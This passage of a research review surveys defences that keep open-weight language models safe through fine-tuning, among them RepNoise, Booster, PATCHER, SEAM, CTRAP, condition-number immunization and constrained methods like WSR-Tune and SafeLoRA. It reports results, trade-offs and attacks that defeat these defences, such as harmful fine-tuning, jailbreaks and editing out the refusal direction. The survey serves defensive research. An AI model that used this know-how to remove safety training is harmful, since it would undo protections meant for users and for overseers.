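RepNoise might also hinder content moderation, as toxicity filters did. Rosati and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to tell harmful from harmless questions and answers. The classifiers were significantly less accurate with an earlier RepNoise model than with the original. They present this as evidence that the defence removes harmful information, but an abuse detector needs that information. Fully fine-tuning the model as a detector might restore it, so the results suggest some loss on harmless tasks close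 to the harmful domain but don't measure how large it is.

### Results from newer defences

Several later methods also change safety training so that its effects last through fine-tuning. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during this training, so that the model learns to refuse even when they shift. Booster reduces how much a simulated training step on harmful data can improve the model's performance on harmful answers.

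*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) compares these methods and RepNoise with plain safety training on three models. A separate safety model filtered harmful examples out of the training data before fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on the new task after fine-tuning.

| Safety stage | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 41.7 | 57.7 | 59.7 |
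| RepNoise | 37.2 | 57.1 | 63.4 |
| Vaccine | 22.4 | 53.0 | 62.6 |
| Booster | 43.6 | 57.1 | 69.0 |

The same defence can raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. Vaccine lowered accuracy by 19.3 points on Llama-3-8B but raised it by 2.9 on Qwen-2-7B. RepNoise had not harmed Llama-2's performance on the GEM tasks, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 4.5 points here. The reported variation between runs is at most 1.2 points, so the largest differences are probably not due to chance. The defences' settings may suit some models better than others, and a result from a single model could make a defence look more or less harmful than it usually is.

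*Antibody* includes a cleaner test, with no harmful examples in the fine-tuning data at all. The team trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model solved 12.2% of the test problems after plain safety training, 12.3% with Vaccine, 16.5% with Booster and 15.8% with Antibody. During the safety stage, Antibody adds a penalty for

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi - \theta\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

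$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is the model's error on harmful answers, and $\phi$ ranges over all weights within distance $\rho$ of the current ones. The penalty is therefore the largest reduction in that error that a small change in the weights could produce. When the penalty is low, an attacker gains little from the first steps of training. Booster amounts to the same penalty with a fixed strength, while Antibody adjusts the strength as it trains. Antibody also adds a refusal term to the safety stage and gives suspicious examples less weight during fine-tuning.

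It is surprising that such a penalty would help a model learn mathematics. Plain safety training may have damaged the comparison model, as it made 20 passes through the safety data at a learning rate 50 times that of the later fine-tuning. The penalty may have reduced this damage. The test didn't include a model without any safety stage, so we can't tell whether Booster and Antibody improved Llama-2's ability to learn or only harmed it less. Either way, they caused no more loss on this task than plain safety training did.

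PATCHER, described in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), is closer to TAR. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records the total change in its weights, $\delta$. It then trains the original to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta + \delta, D_{\text{safe}}) + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta, D_{\text{safe}})$$

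$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the error on a set of safe answers, $D_{\text{safe}}$. The first term trains the model to answer safely even after the attack has shifted its weights, and the second trains it to do so without the attack. PATCHER keeps the same $\delta$ for 1,000 training steps, whereas TAR reuses none of its attacks. This reuse saves enough compute to make long simulated attacks practical. PATCHER's loss also rewards safe answers, while TAR's rewards a failure to learn dangerous text, so PATCHER's might interfere less with other learning.

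The PATCHER team fine-tuned a protected 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 800 GSM8K problems mixed with 200 harmful examples. They report that it learned the mathematics about as well as a model with plain safety training. They also varied $\alpha$, which sets how much the simulated attack counts, and accuracy stayed stable across a wide range of values even as resistance improved. If the defence were steadily reducing the model's capacity to learn, stronger versions should have scored worse. But school mathematics is far from anything the model had learned to refuse, and the harmful examples meant the fine-tuning was not purely harmless.

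### A good result after fine-tuning can hide other damage

T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine that protects selected layers, shows that testing a model only after fine-tuning can miss damage to its harmless abilities. Its developers measured those abilities by accuracy on the tasks the model was fine-tuned for. When Hossain and colleagues applied T-Vaccine to two Llama-3-8B models and tested them before any further training, MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from about 40% to about 8%. The instruction-tuned version often copied an example from the prompt or stopped before giving an answer. A hospital might successfully fine-tune such a model for one narrow job, then find that it could do little else.

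The same team found a similar collapse with CTRL, a defence that rewrites training data to make it safer. Here they also trained a model on the original data mixture, without CTRL's rewriting, and that model did just as badly. This suggests that the data or training settings caused the damage, rather than CTRL's technique.

Outsiders can check few of these defences directly. According to *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), among published methods that offered some resistance to harmful fine-tuning, only TAR and RepNoise had protected models released by their developers. For newer methods, researchers usually have to rebuild the defence themselves, and their choice of settings can change the result. Booster first lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points, but by only 8 after Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings.

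## Can a model be made hard to train on purpose, and only for some tasks or users?

This is partly possible. Researchers have built language models that stop working when someone trains them on harmful text but still learn ordinary tasks about as well as undefended models do. They have also built small models that fine-tune less well for anyone who lacks a secret held by the developer. No one has yet shown that a model can resist a harmful task and still learn a harmless one that uses similar data, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this to be difficult.

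### Why some training is slow

Gradient descent, the basic method behind fine-tuning, repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Its speed depends on how the error surface curves. Where that surface forms a long, narrow valley, for example, the steps must be short to avoid bouncing up the steep sides, but short steps make little progress along the nearly flat floor.

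The Hessian, the matrix of the error's second derivatives, describes this curvature in every direction. Its condition number is

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are its largest and smallest singular values. For a bowl-shaped error, these are the curvatures in the steepest and gentlest directions. A perfectly round bowl has $\kappa = 1$, and a narrow valley has a large $\kappa$.

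If the error is quadratic, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance to the best parameters by $1 - \eta\sigma$ in a direction with curvature $\sigma$. The best fixed step size, $2/(\sigma_{\max} + \sigma_{\min})$, balances the steepest direction against the gentlest. In the worst case, each step then multiplies the remaining distance by

$$\frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1}$$

With curvatures of 10 and 1, $\kappa$ is 10 and this factor is 9/11, or about 0.82. Cutting the distance to a thousandth then takes about 35 steps. With curvatures of 1,000 and 1, the factor is 0.998 and the same reduction takes about 3,450 steps. When $\kappa$ is large, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to it.

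### Raising the condition number for one task

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, use this relationship to define a model that resists one task but not another. They study linear probing, in which the user keeps a pretrained feature extractor fixed and trains only a linear classifier on its output. In their theory the feature extractor is also linear, so a single matrix $\theta$ describes it. If the rows of $X$ are the inputs in the user's dataset, the Hessian for training the classifier is

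$$H(\theta) = \theta^{\top} K \theta, \qquad K = X^{\top} X$$

The developer can't control the user's data but can choose $\theta$. An immunized $\theta$ makes the condition number for harmful data much larger than it would be without a feature extractor. It must not raise the condition number for harmless data, and the model must still perform well on the harmless task.

To find such a matrix, the team minimizes the ordinary error on the harmless task plus two penalties. The penalty $R_{\text{ill}}$ applies to the Hessian for harmful data, and $R_{\text{well}}$ to the Hessian for harmless data:

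$$R_{\text{ill}} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{2k}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sigma_{\min}^2}, \qquad R_{\text{well}} = \frac{1}{2}\sigma_{\max}^2 - \frac{1}{2k}\sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of singular values $\sigma_i$. Reducing $R_{\text{well}}$ brings the largest squared singular value closer to the average, which makes the bowl rounder. Reducing $R_{\text{ill}}$ pushes the smallest one further below the average, which makes the valley narrower. The team proved that each penalty moves the condition number in the intended direction when applied alone with small enough steps, but the proof doesn't cover applying both penalties together.

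They measure success with the relative immunization ratio:

$$\text{RIR} = \frac{\kappa_{\text{harmful}}(\theta)\,/\,\kappa_{\text{harmful}}(I)}{\kappa_{\text{harmless}}(\theta)\,/\,\kappa_{\text{harmless}}(I)}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for having no feature extractor. A ratio far above 1 means the harmful task became much harder to learn relative to the harmless one.

In a test on house data, predicting the sale price represented the harmful task and predicting the lot size represented the harmless one. The condition number rose 19-fold for the harmful task and fell to about a twentieth of its original value for the harmless one, so the ratio of the two changes was 356. With $R_{\text{ill}}$ alone, the condition number rose 90-fold for the harmful task but also 72-fold for the harmless one, a ratio of only 1.2.

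The team then tried the method on two deep image models, ResNet18 and ViT. They had to compare each model with its own earlier version instead of with $I$. The harmless task was ImageNet classification, on which the models had been pretrained. The stand-ins for harmful tasks were identifying cars and guessing the country where someone took a photo.

| Model and blocked task | Change in $\kappa$, blocked task | Change in $\kappa$, ImageNet | Ratio | ImageNet accuracy, before and after (%) |
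|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 3.5 | 68.2, 62.4 |
| ResNet18, countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 8.7 | 68.2, 65.0 |
| ViT, cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 34.5 | 81.8, 82.8 |
| ViT, countries | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 41.3 | 81.8, 83.2 |

The ratio can make a defence look stronger than it is, because it also rises when the harmless task gets easier. For ResNet18 and cars, an attacker would need only about 2.4 times as many steps if the simple theory holds. The model also lost almost six points on ImageNet. The model already knew the harmless task, so the results don't show whether a new one would stay easy to learn.

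The theory covers only a linear classifier on a linear feature extractor. The tests on deep models also measured only the training of a linear classifier on fixed features, but someone who fine-tunes all the weights can change the features too. A large condition number slows learning but doesn't lower the best score the user can eventually reach. In the linear case, an attacker could avoid the delay by ignoring the feature extractor or calculating the best classifier directly.

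*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* applies a similar idea to deep networks. Its method, SpecDef, inserts extra linear layers and enlarges singular values in the weights, with a compensating change that keeps the model's output the same. The modified model is much slower to train, but benchmarks would show no difference from the original. SpecDef slows learning from all data, so it would hinder a vaccine laboratory fine-tuning the model as much as an attacker.

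### When harmful and harmless data look alike

The same matrix $\theta$ shapes the Hessian for both tasks, which limits how differently it can affect them. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the two datasets vary along the same directions, in the same order of importance, no $\theta$ can make one task as hard as possible while making the other as easy as possible.

The formula for $H(\theta)$ also contains the inputs but not the labels. Suppose two people train classifiers on the same virology papers, one to find vaccine targets and the other to find dangerous mutations. Their Hessians are identical, so any $\theta$ that slows training for one slows it equally for the other. In a deep network the labels also affect the curvature, so the result may not carry over exactly. It still suggests that selectively blocking a task will be hardest when the tasks to be spared are near-domain tasks.

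*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop a model from learning one subject by keeping certain gates in its network closed. Many language models contain gates whose output and slope are both close to zero when their input is negative enough. A gate in this state is closed, and training can make almost no adjustment through it. The method trains a disposable copy of the model on some forbidden material to see which gates respond, then trains the original to keep those gates closed on such material.

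An experiment that led to the method suggests that only part of the learning goes through such routes. The team trained Qwen3.5-2B on facts about invented authors while blocking, in each layer, all adjustments through the 10% of channels that had responded most to a separate sample of facts about the same authors. The model's gain from training fell by only 24%. A harmless subject that depends on the same gates would presumably become harder to learn too.

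### Models that break when someone trains them for harm

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed that a model should give people with harmful purposes no advantage over starting from random weights. They measure the advantage on a dataset $D_n$ of $n$ examples as

$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta) = \max_{f} \mathcal{M}\left(f(\theta, D_n)\right) - \max_{f} \mathcal{M}\left(f(\theta_r, D_n)\right)$$

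Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the score, $f$ ranges over the fine-tuning procedures that the user has the resources to try, $\theta$ is the pretrained model and $\theta_r$ is a randomly initialized one. A developer wants this quantity to be zero or less for harmful tasks and to stay high for harmless ones, which is nearly the same as wanting the model to remain fine-tunable on the harmless tasks.

Their method simulates attacks during training, an approach that TAR later adapted for larger language models. They tested it on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The blocked task was to identify a person's gender after the team made all pronouns neutral, and the permitted task was to identify the person's profession.

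An attacker who tried 50 combinations of training settings did hardly better at the blocked task than if they had started from random weights. The blocked model learned to identify people's professions from a few examples better than the original model did, but the blocking procedure had already trained it on that task. Henderson and colleagues left open whether such a model could still learn other harmless tasks.

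Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, go further with SEAM, which makes harmful training damage the model's general abilities. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers, and $g_b$ the gradient of its error on harmless ones. A small training step of size $\eta$ on harmful data changes the harmless error by about

$$-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b = -\eta\, \|g_a\|\, \|g_b\| \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

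SEAM pushes the cosine below zero, so that each step towards harmful answers increases the error on harmless ones. Its full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{up}} + \beta \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

Minimizing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$ raises the error on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage in the process. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to keep refusing harmful prompts, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the loss terms.

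The team attacked a protected Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmful examples. At the highest learning rate, its average score on four general tests fell from 50.8 to 26.6. In a similarly strong attack, it answered questions with strings of disconnected words. An undefended model still scored 50.2 and gave harmful answers. Under weaker attacks, the protected model lost less ability but still refused most harmful requests.

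CTRAP, from Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, sets a similar trap by minimizing

$$\ell(\theta; D_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\left(\theta - \alpha \nabla_{\theta}\, \ell(\theta; D_{\text{harm}});\; D_{\text{general}}\right)$$

The first term is ordinary safety training. The second simulates one training step on harmful data, then rewards the resulting model for answering ordinary prompts with only the word "error". The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the trap, and $\alpha$ is now the size of the simulated step.

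Both teams fine-tuned protected and unprotected models on harmless tasks. The SEAM scores are for Llama-2-7B. The CTRAP scores are averages over Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and the unprotected models in the CTRAP comparison had plain safety training.

| Defence | Harmless task | Without the trap | With the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | Film reviews (SST-2) | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| SEAM | News topics (AG News) | 90.0 | 89.7 |
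| SEAM | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| SEAM | Instructions (AlpacaEval) | 40.4 | 43.7 |
| SEAM | Medical questions (MMLU) | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| SEAM | Law and politics questions (MMLU) | 52.8 | 53.5 |
| CTRAP | Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| CTRAP | News topics (AG News) | 85.6 | 84.9 |
| CTRAP | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 40.7 | 40.7 |

These are good results for tasks far from the harmful data. The individual results behind the CTRAP averages vary, however. In mathematics, Qwen2-7B lost 3.0 points while Gemma-2-9B gained 3.1. *SDD* (2025) reports that, after harmless fine-tuning, a model with a third defence of this kind also had general ability comparable to an undefended model's.

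Llama-2 may also be an unusually easy case for SEAM. Before any fine-tuning, the defence lowered Llama-2-7B's general score by only 0.8 points, but it lowered the newer Llama-3-8B's score by 6.3 points, from 61.5 to 55.2. The harmless fine-tuning tests don't show whether a model that loses this much ability also becomes harder to fine-tune.

### Could harmless training set off the collapse?

The SEAM team looked for accidental collapse and found none. After training on the Alpaca instructions, the protected model's general score went from 50.9 to 51.5. This was an easy test because the team had also used Alpaca examples to build the protection. When harmful examples made up 20% of the data, the score was still 50.8, so a customer who overlooks some harmful text in a large dataset wouldn't necessarily ruin the model.

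A harder test used 2,000 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. The general score rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and the share of safe prompts that the model wrongly refused fell from 16% to 8%. However, this training used LoRA, and even deliberately harmful training with LoRA lowered the general score only to between 43.6 and 48.6, depending on the settings. A LoRA test could therefore miss a collapse that full fine-tuning would cause.

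Another result suggests that the trap also works on harmful data that wasn't used to set it. The team set the trap with half of the categories in a dataset of harmful questions and answers, then attacked with the other half. At the highest learning rate, the model's score still collapsed to 26.6. This helps against attackers, but it leaves unclear which data is safe to train on and which would make the model collapse. For example, a company might train a model to write abusive messages to test its own moderation system, and the data would look harmful even though the purpose is harmless.

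Anyone who triggered the collapse by accident would find it hard to reverse. The team trained a collapsed model for 50 passes over 10,000 examples, and its score rose from 24.5 to no more than 25.8. A user who had kept the original download could start again from it, but would lose the training already done.

The trap also does little against attackers who don't use fine-tuning. When the team edited the weights directly to remove the activation direction associated with refusal, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 99% on the undefended model. Adding more varied refusal training lowered the success rate to 36%. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which covers fifteen defences including SEAM and CTRAP, argues that defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken as training continues.

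### Hiding which parameters to train

Private-mask pretraining makes all fine-tuning less effective for anyone without the private mask, rather than trying to recognize harmful data. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) first gives a commercial reason for doing this. Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can adapt it cheaply and capture value that would otherwise go to the developer. The other reason is to prevent harmful fine-tuning.

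During a short warm-up, the developer identifies the 70% of parameters with the largest gradients. This list is the mask. For the rest of pretraining, the developer trains only those parameters and leaves the other 30% at their random starting values. The released model uses all the parameters, but only the developer knows which ones it trained. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts both groups, and the team argues that changing the untrained parameters disrupts what the model has learned.

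Their mathematical argument shows that disturbing the untrained parameters causes damage proportional to the square of the step size. But pretraining never optimized those parameters, so moving them might also improve the model, by an amount proportional to the step size itself. For small steps, that improvement would outweigh the damage, so the argument doesn't establish that fine-tuning must suffer.

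The evidence is therefore experimental. The team pretrained models with 1.1 billion parameters, the same size as TinyLlama, with and without the mask. They then fully fine-tuned both versions on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, as a user without the mask would. The table shows accuracy in per cent on four of these tasks.

| Task | Chance | Untuned, ordinary | Untuned, masked | Tuned, ordinary | Tuned, masked |
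|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 50 | 50.7 | 50.8 | 83.1 | 76.0 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 50 | 50.6 | 50.7 | 79.4 | 63.8 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 33 | 36.8 | 32.8 | 71.2 | 59.5 |
| RTE (a smaller version of the same task) | 50 | 52.7 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 46.6 |

Fine-tuning clearly worked less well on the masked model, and neither trying three learning rates nor training for longer closed the gap. But "non-fine-tunable" is too strong, because the masked model still gained 78% as much as the ordinary model on SST-2 and 45% as much on QNLI. Results with LoRA were similar: the masked model scored 72.1 against the ordinary model's 80.6 on SST-2, and 62.5 against 78.7 on QNLI.

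The team also claims that the mask preserves the released model's abilities, but the untuned scores are weak evidence for this. Both untuned models score close to chance on all four tasks, so the scores would be similar even if the mask had damaged the model. If the mask did damage it, the masked model might fine-tune poorly because it learned less during pretraining, rather than because its users lack the mask.

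Both versions were also trained on very little data. Pretraining ran for 20,000 updates, each on 32 sequences of 256 tokens. That is about 164 million tokens, or one for every seven parameters. The 1-billion-parameter models in the weight-decay experiments were trained on at least 20 tokens per parameter. The mask might have a larger or smaller effect on a fully trained model.

People who have the mask can train only the parameters the developer trained. On TinyLlama, they matched or beat users without the mask on every task, with the largest advantages on tasks such as MNLI and spotting duplicate questions. But the team says the mask only partly makes up for the lost adaptability, so even authorized users may get a less adaptable model than ordinary pretraining would have produced.

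The mask may also be hard to keep secret. The team argues that an outsider couldn't identify it from the sizes of the gradients, because those of trained and untrained parameters overlap. But they report that the gradients closest to zero, which they left out of their chart, belong mostly to the untrained parameters. The developer would also have to hide the random starting weights, because anyone who could regenerate them would see which parameters had never changed.

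### Locking the model with a key

A developer can also withhold some of the weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, a method meant to protect valuable models from unauthorized use. The developer chooses a small set of especially influential weights, stores their positions and values as a key, and sets them to zero in the copy it distributes. Restoring the weights from the key makes the model work again.

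Earlier locks of this kind often failed after fine-tuning because the changed weights worked without the key. AdaLoc avoids this by confining all later training to the weights in the key, so the distributed part never changes. In tests on image and text classification, authorized users got results as good as or better than those from full fine-tuning. Without the key, accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, was 1.02%, about the same as guessing.

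AdaLoc therefore seems to preserve fine-tunability for authorized users better than private-mask pretraining does, but nobody else can use the model. Neither method limits what an authorized person trains the model to do. Someone with the AdaLoc key has a complete working copy, which they could train to do harm or pass on to others. The protection depends on the developer giving the key only to trustworthy people, much as companies vet customers before giving them access. The developer can't take the key back once someone has copied it.

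## What is lost when fine-tuning is constrained to keep a model safe?

Constrained fine-tuning often reduces accuracy on the new task by a few percentage points, but the effect depends heavily on the method and the model. In one set of mathematics tests, it ranged from a gain of almost five points to a loss of about 21. Keeping a model close to its original weights protects old abilities but limits new learning, and this trade-off probably gets worse when a developer updates the same model many times.

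### Harmless training can weaken safeguards

Developers constrain fine-tuning because harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models and had a larger model rate how harmful their answers to 520 harmful requests were, from 1 (harmless) to 5. Training on 100 school mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.42 with full fine-tuning and 3.63 with LoRA. Openly harmful data raised it to 3.98 and 4.55 respectively, so the increase from the mathematics problems was more than 70% as large.

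The same problems barely affected Llama-3.2-3B, whose harmfulness score went from 1.11 to 1.38 with full fine-tuning and to 1.10 with LoRA. The LoRA result contradicts the paper's claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

Fine-tuning may reduce safety partly because of poor training settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) lowered a 16% rate of unsafe responses by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps more carefully. They argue that poor settings, rather than an inherent trade-off, often cause the loss of safety. A fair test of a constraint should therefore compare constrained fine-tuning with well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning.

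Measurement problems can also exaggerate the damage to safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models for five passes through datasets with checkable answers. Harmfulness usually rose in the first two passes and then fell. After the last pass, when accuracy on the new task was generally highest, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

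### How training can drift into sensitive directions

Training a model on mathematics often changes its parameters along the few directions that its safeguards seem to depend on strongly. This is surprising because the model has billions of parameters, so such training should miss those directions almost entirely. Springer and colleagues (not the group that studied overtraining) offer an explanation.

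Let $\theta^*$ be the weights before fine-tuning and $g$ the gradient of the error on the new task at that point. After a short training time $t$, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3)$$

The argument has four steps:

1. A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights damages the safeguard by about $\frac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{\top} F \Delta\theta$. The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly each direction affects the safe answers. It is large in only a few directions.
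2. At the start, the gradient for an unrelated task points almost entirely away from those directions, so the term $-t\,g$ does little harm.
3. As the weights move, the gradient itself changes. The second term describes this change. If it points partly into the sensitive directions, movement in them grows with $t^2$.
4. The damage grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with $t^4$. Training for twice as long would do 16 times the damage.

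This would explain why safeguards can seem stable for a while and then fail quickly. It would also mean a constraint calculated once, before training, can become outdated as the sensitive directions shift. Recalculating it during training would take more compute and could remove more of what the model needs to learn the new task.

The experiments support only part of the theory. They confirm that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. In full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA, a measure of how far the weights moved in these directions also separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. The main experiments don't test whether damage grows with the fourth power of training time. The stated bounds also leave an error term that grows with the cube, which is larger than the fourth power when $t$ is very small. The third step is an assumption about the task and the model,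 so the theory doesn't prove that every harmless task will damage safeguards.

### Freezing part of the model

The simplest constraint is to freeze the parameters that matter most for safety and train the rest. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tried this on a safety-trained Llama-2-7B in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. With nothing frozen, 54% of attacks succeeded after fine-tuning. Freezing 10% of the parameters reduced this to 34%, and freezing 50% to 18%.

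They argue that freezing individual parameters works poorly because safety depends on combinations of them. Their method, WSR-Tune, first changes the coordinates in which it describes each weight matrix. It runs harmful prompts and refusals through the model and collects the inputs to each layer in a matrix $H$. It then finds the main directions in those inputs and rewrites the weights $W$ in terms of them:

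$$H H^{\top} = U \Sigma U^{\top}, \qquad \widetilde{W} = W U$$

The columns of $U$ are the directions, and $\Sigma$ gives their strengths. This rewriting does not change the model's behaviour. WSR-Tune then measures how strongly each entry of $\widetilde{W}$ affects the error on safety examples, freezes the 10% with the strongest effect and trains the others. Freezing one entry of $\widetilde{W}$ preserves one combination of the original parameters, even though each of those parameters can still change.

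The table compares WSR-Tune with other constraints on chat models fine-tuned on the GSM8K mathematics problems. SN-Tune freezes neurons linked to safety. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the training data. After fine-tuning, Resta adds a "safety vector" to the weights, and SafeDelta keeps only selected parts of the changes fine-tuning made to the weights. "Attacks" is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals).

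| Constraint | Llama-2-7B: attacks | Llama-2-7B: accuracy | Qwen-2.5-7B: attacks | Qwen-2.5-7B: accuracy | Gemma-2-9B: attacks | Gemma-2-9B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 | 41.2 | 3.6 | 67.3 | 5.4 | 69.8 |
| SN-Tune | 27.2 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 69.5 | 36.9 | 74.4 |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9 | 39.0 | 2.7 | 70.8 | 5.0 | 70.8 |
| SafeInstr | 13.6 | 38.4 | 6.7 | 67.7 | 8.5 | 70.9 |
| Resta | 10.6 | 36.9 | 1.8 | 66.9 | 4.6 | 57.9 |
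| SafeDelta | 5.6 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 66.9 | 4.5 | 64.4 |

On Llama-2-7B, WSR-Tune prevented two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. On Qwen and Gemma, it improved both safety and accuracy. The constraint may have produced these gains only by limiting the damage that direct tuning can do to finished models, as in the Shadow-FT and GIFT experiments, rather than by helping the models learn.

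Surprisingly, SN-Tune made all three models less safe than unconstrained training did. This might be partly because the team chose a separate learning rate for each method.

Freezing part of the model reduced accuracy slightly, but the loss did not grow steadily with the share frozen. Llama-2-7B fine-tuned with WSR-Tune scored 38.8% on GSM8K with 1% of the coefficients frozen, 39.0% with 10%, 40.4% with 30% and 37.8% with 50%, compared with 41.2% for unconstrained training. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error of each score is about 1.3 points. The 50% result suggests a real but small loss. School mathematics may not need many trainable parameters, and accuracy might fall more on a task that requires a lot of new knowledge.

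### Projecting the update

Projection removes part of the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. SafeLoRA compares the aligned model with its base version and treats the difference as the direction of safety training. After ordinary LoRA training, it projects each layer's update onto that direction's subspace if the two are too dissimilar. SaLoRA instead limits updates to directions that should leave the model's processing of safety prompts unchanged.

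Kim and colleagues compared both with ordinary LoRA and with a LoRA version of their own method. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then accuracy on the new task. MATH contains competition math problems, and AG News requires sorting news by topic.

| Model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA | SaLoRA | WSR-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 5.8, 25.3 | 3.9, 22.0 | 6.6, 23.2 | 4.2, 24.0 |
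| Llama-3.1-8B base, GSM8K | 47.5, 57.2 | 10.3, 48.4 | 48.4, 56.4 | 10.4, 59.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 13.9, 36.6 | 12.0, 37.5 | 24.7, 36.2 | 10.5, 36.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AG News | 7.5, 92.8 | 5.7, 83.2 | 9.7, 92.7 | 8.0, 93.3 |

SafeLoRA made the model safer in all four rows but less accurate in three. On AG News, it lowered accuracy by almost 10 points and prevented fewer than two attacks in a hundred. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that SafeLoRA made two Llama models safer and less accurate, with mixed results on Qwen. SaLoRA was less safe and less accurate than ordinary LoRA throughout.

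The most useful comparison uses the Llama-3.1-8B base model, which the team trained for safety before fine-tuning. SafeLoRA and WSR-LoRA made it equally safe, but the WSR-LoRA version scored 11 points higher on mathematics. Most of SafeLoRA's loss in mathematics was therefore due to its method and was not necessary for that level of safety.

The measured loss also depends on the choice of control here. Lisa, a method that alternates between safety data and task data, also used LoRA, but the team's main comparison is with full fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 11.3% on MATH after training with Lisa, 12.1% after full fine-tuning, and 25.3% after ordinary LoRA. The loss was therefore 14 points against ordinary LoRA, which is the matching control, and less than one point against full fine-tuning.

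### Can safety and usefulness be separated in the weights?

Projection and freezing rest on the assumption that a developer can protect safety without also blocking useful learning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and ranked the directions of change by size. If the largest directions were specific to safety, they should affect harmful behaviour much more than mathematical ability.

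The team fine-tuned the models on mathematics and, separately, on harmful answers, then kept only the parts of each update that lay in the leading directions. These parts improved performance at mathematics more than equally large parts in random directions did. They also made the model trained on harmful answers more harmful. Any change in the leading directions seems to have a large effect, whatever the model is learning.

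They then mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, at 20% of the total, and tried to filter the harm out of the resulting update. Removing half of the directions gave the following results for two Qwen-2.5 models, with harmfulness scored from 1 to 5.

| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Filtered update | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Accuracy (%) | 47 | 55 | 60 |
| 1.5B | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.80 | 2.16 |
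| 3B | Accuracy (%) | 61 | 65 | 73 |
| 3B | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.99 |

With filtering, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept about 60% of its gain in mathematics and 40% of its added harmfulness. The larger model kept a third of its gain and about 40% of its added harmfulness. Filtering did not reliably reduce the harm more than the gain in mathematics.

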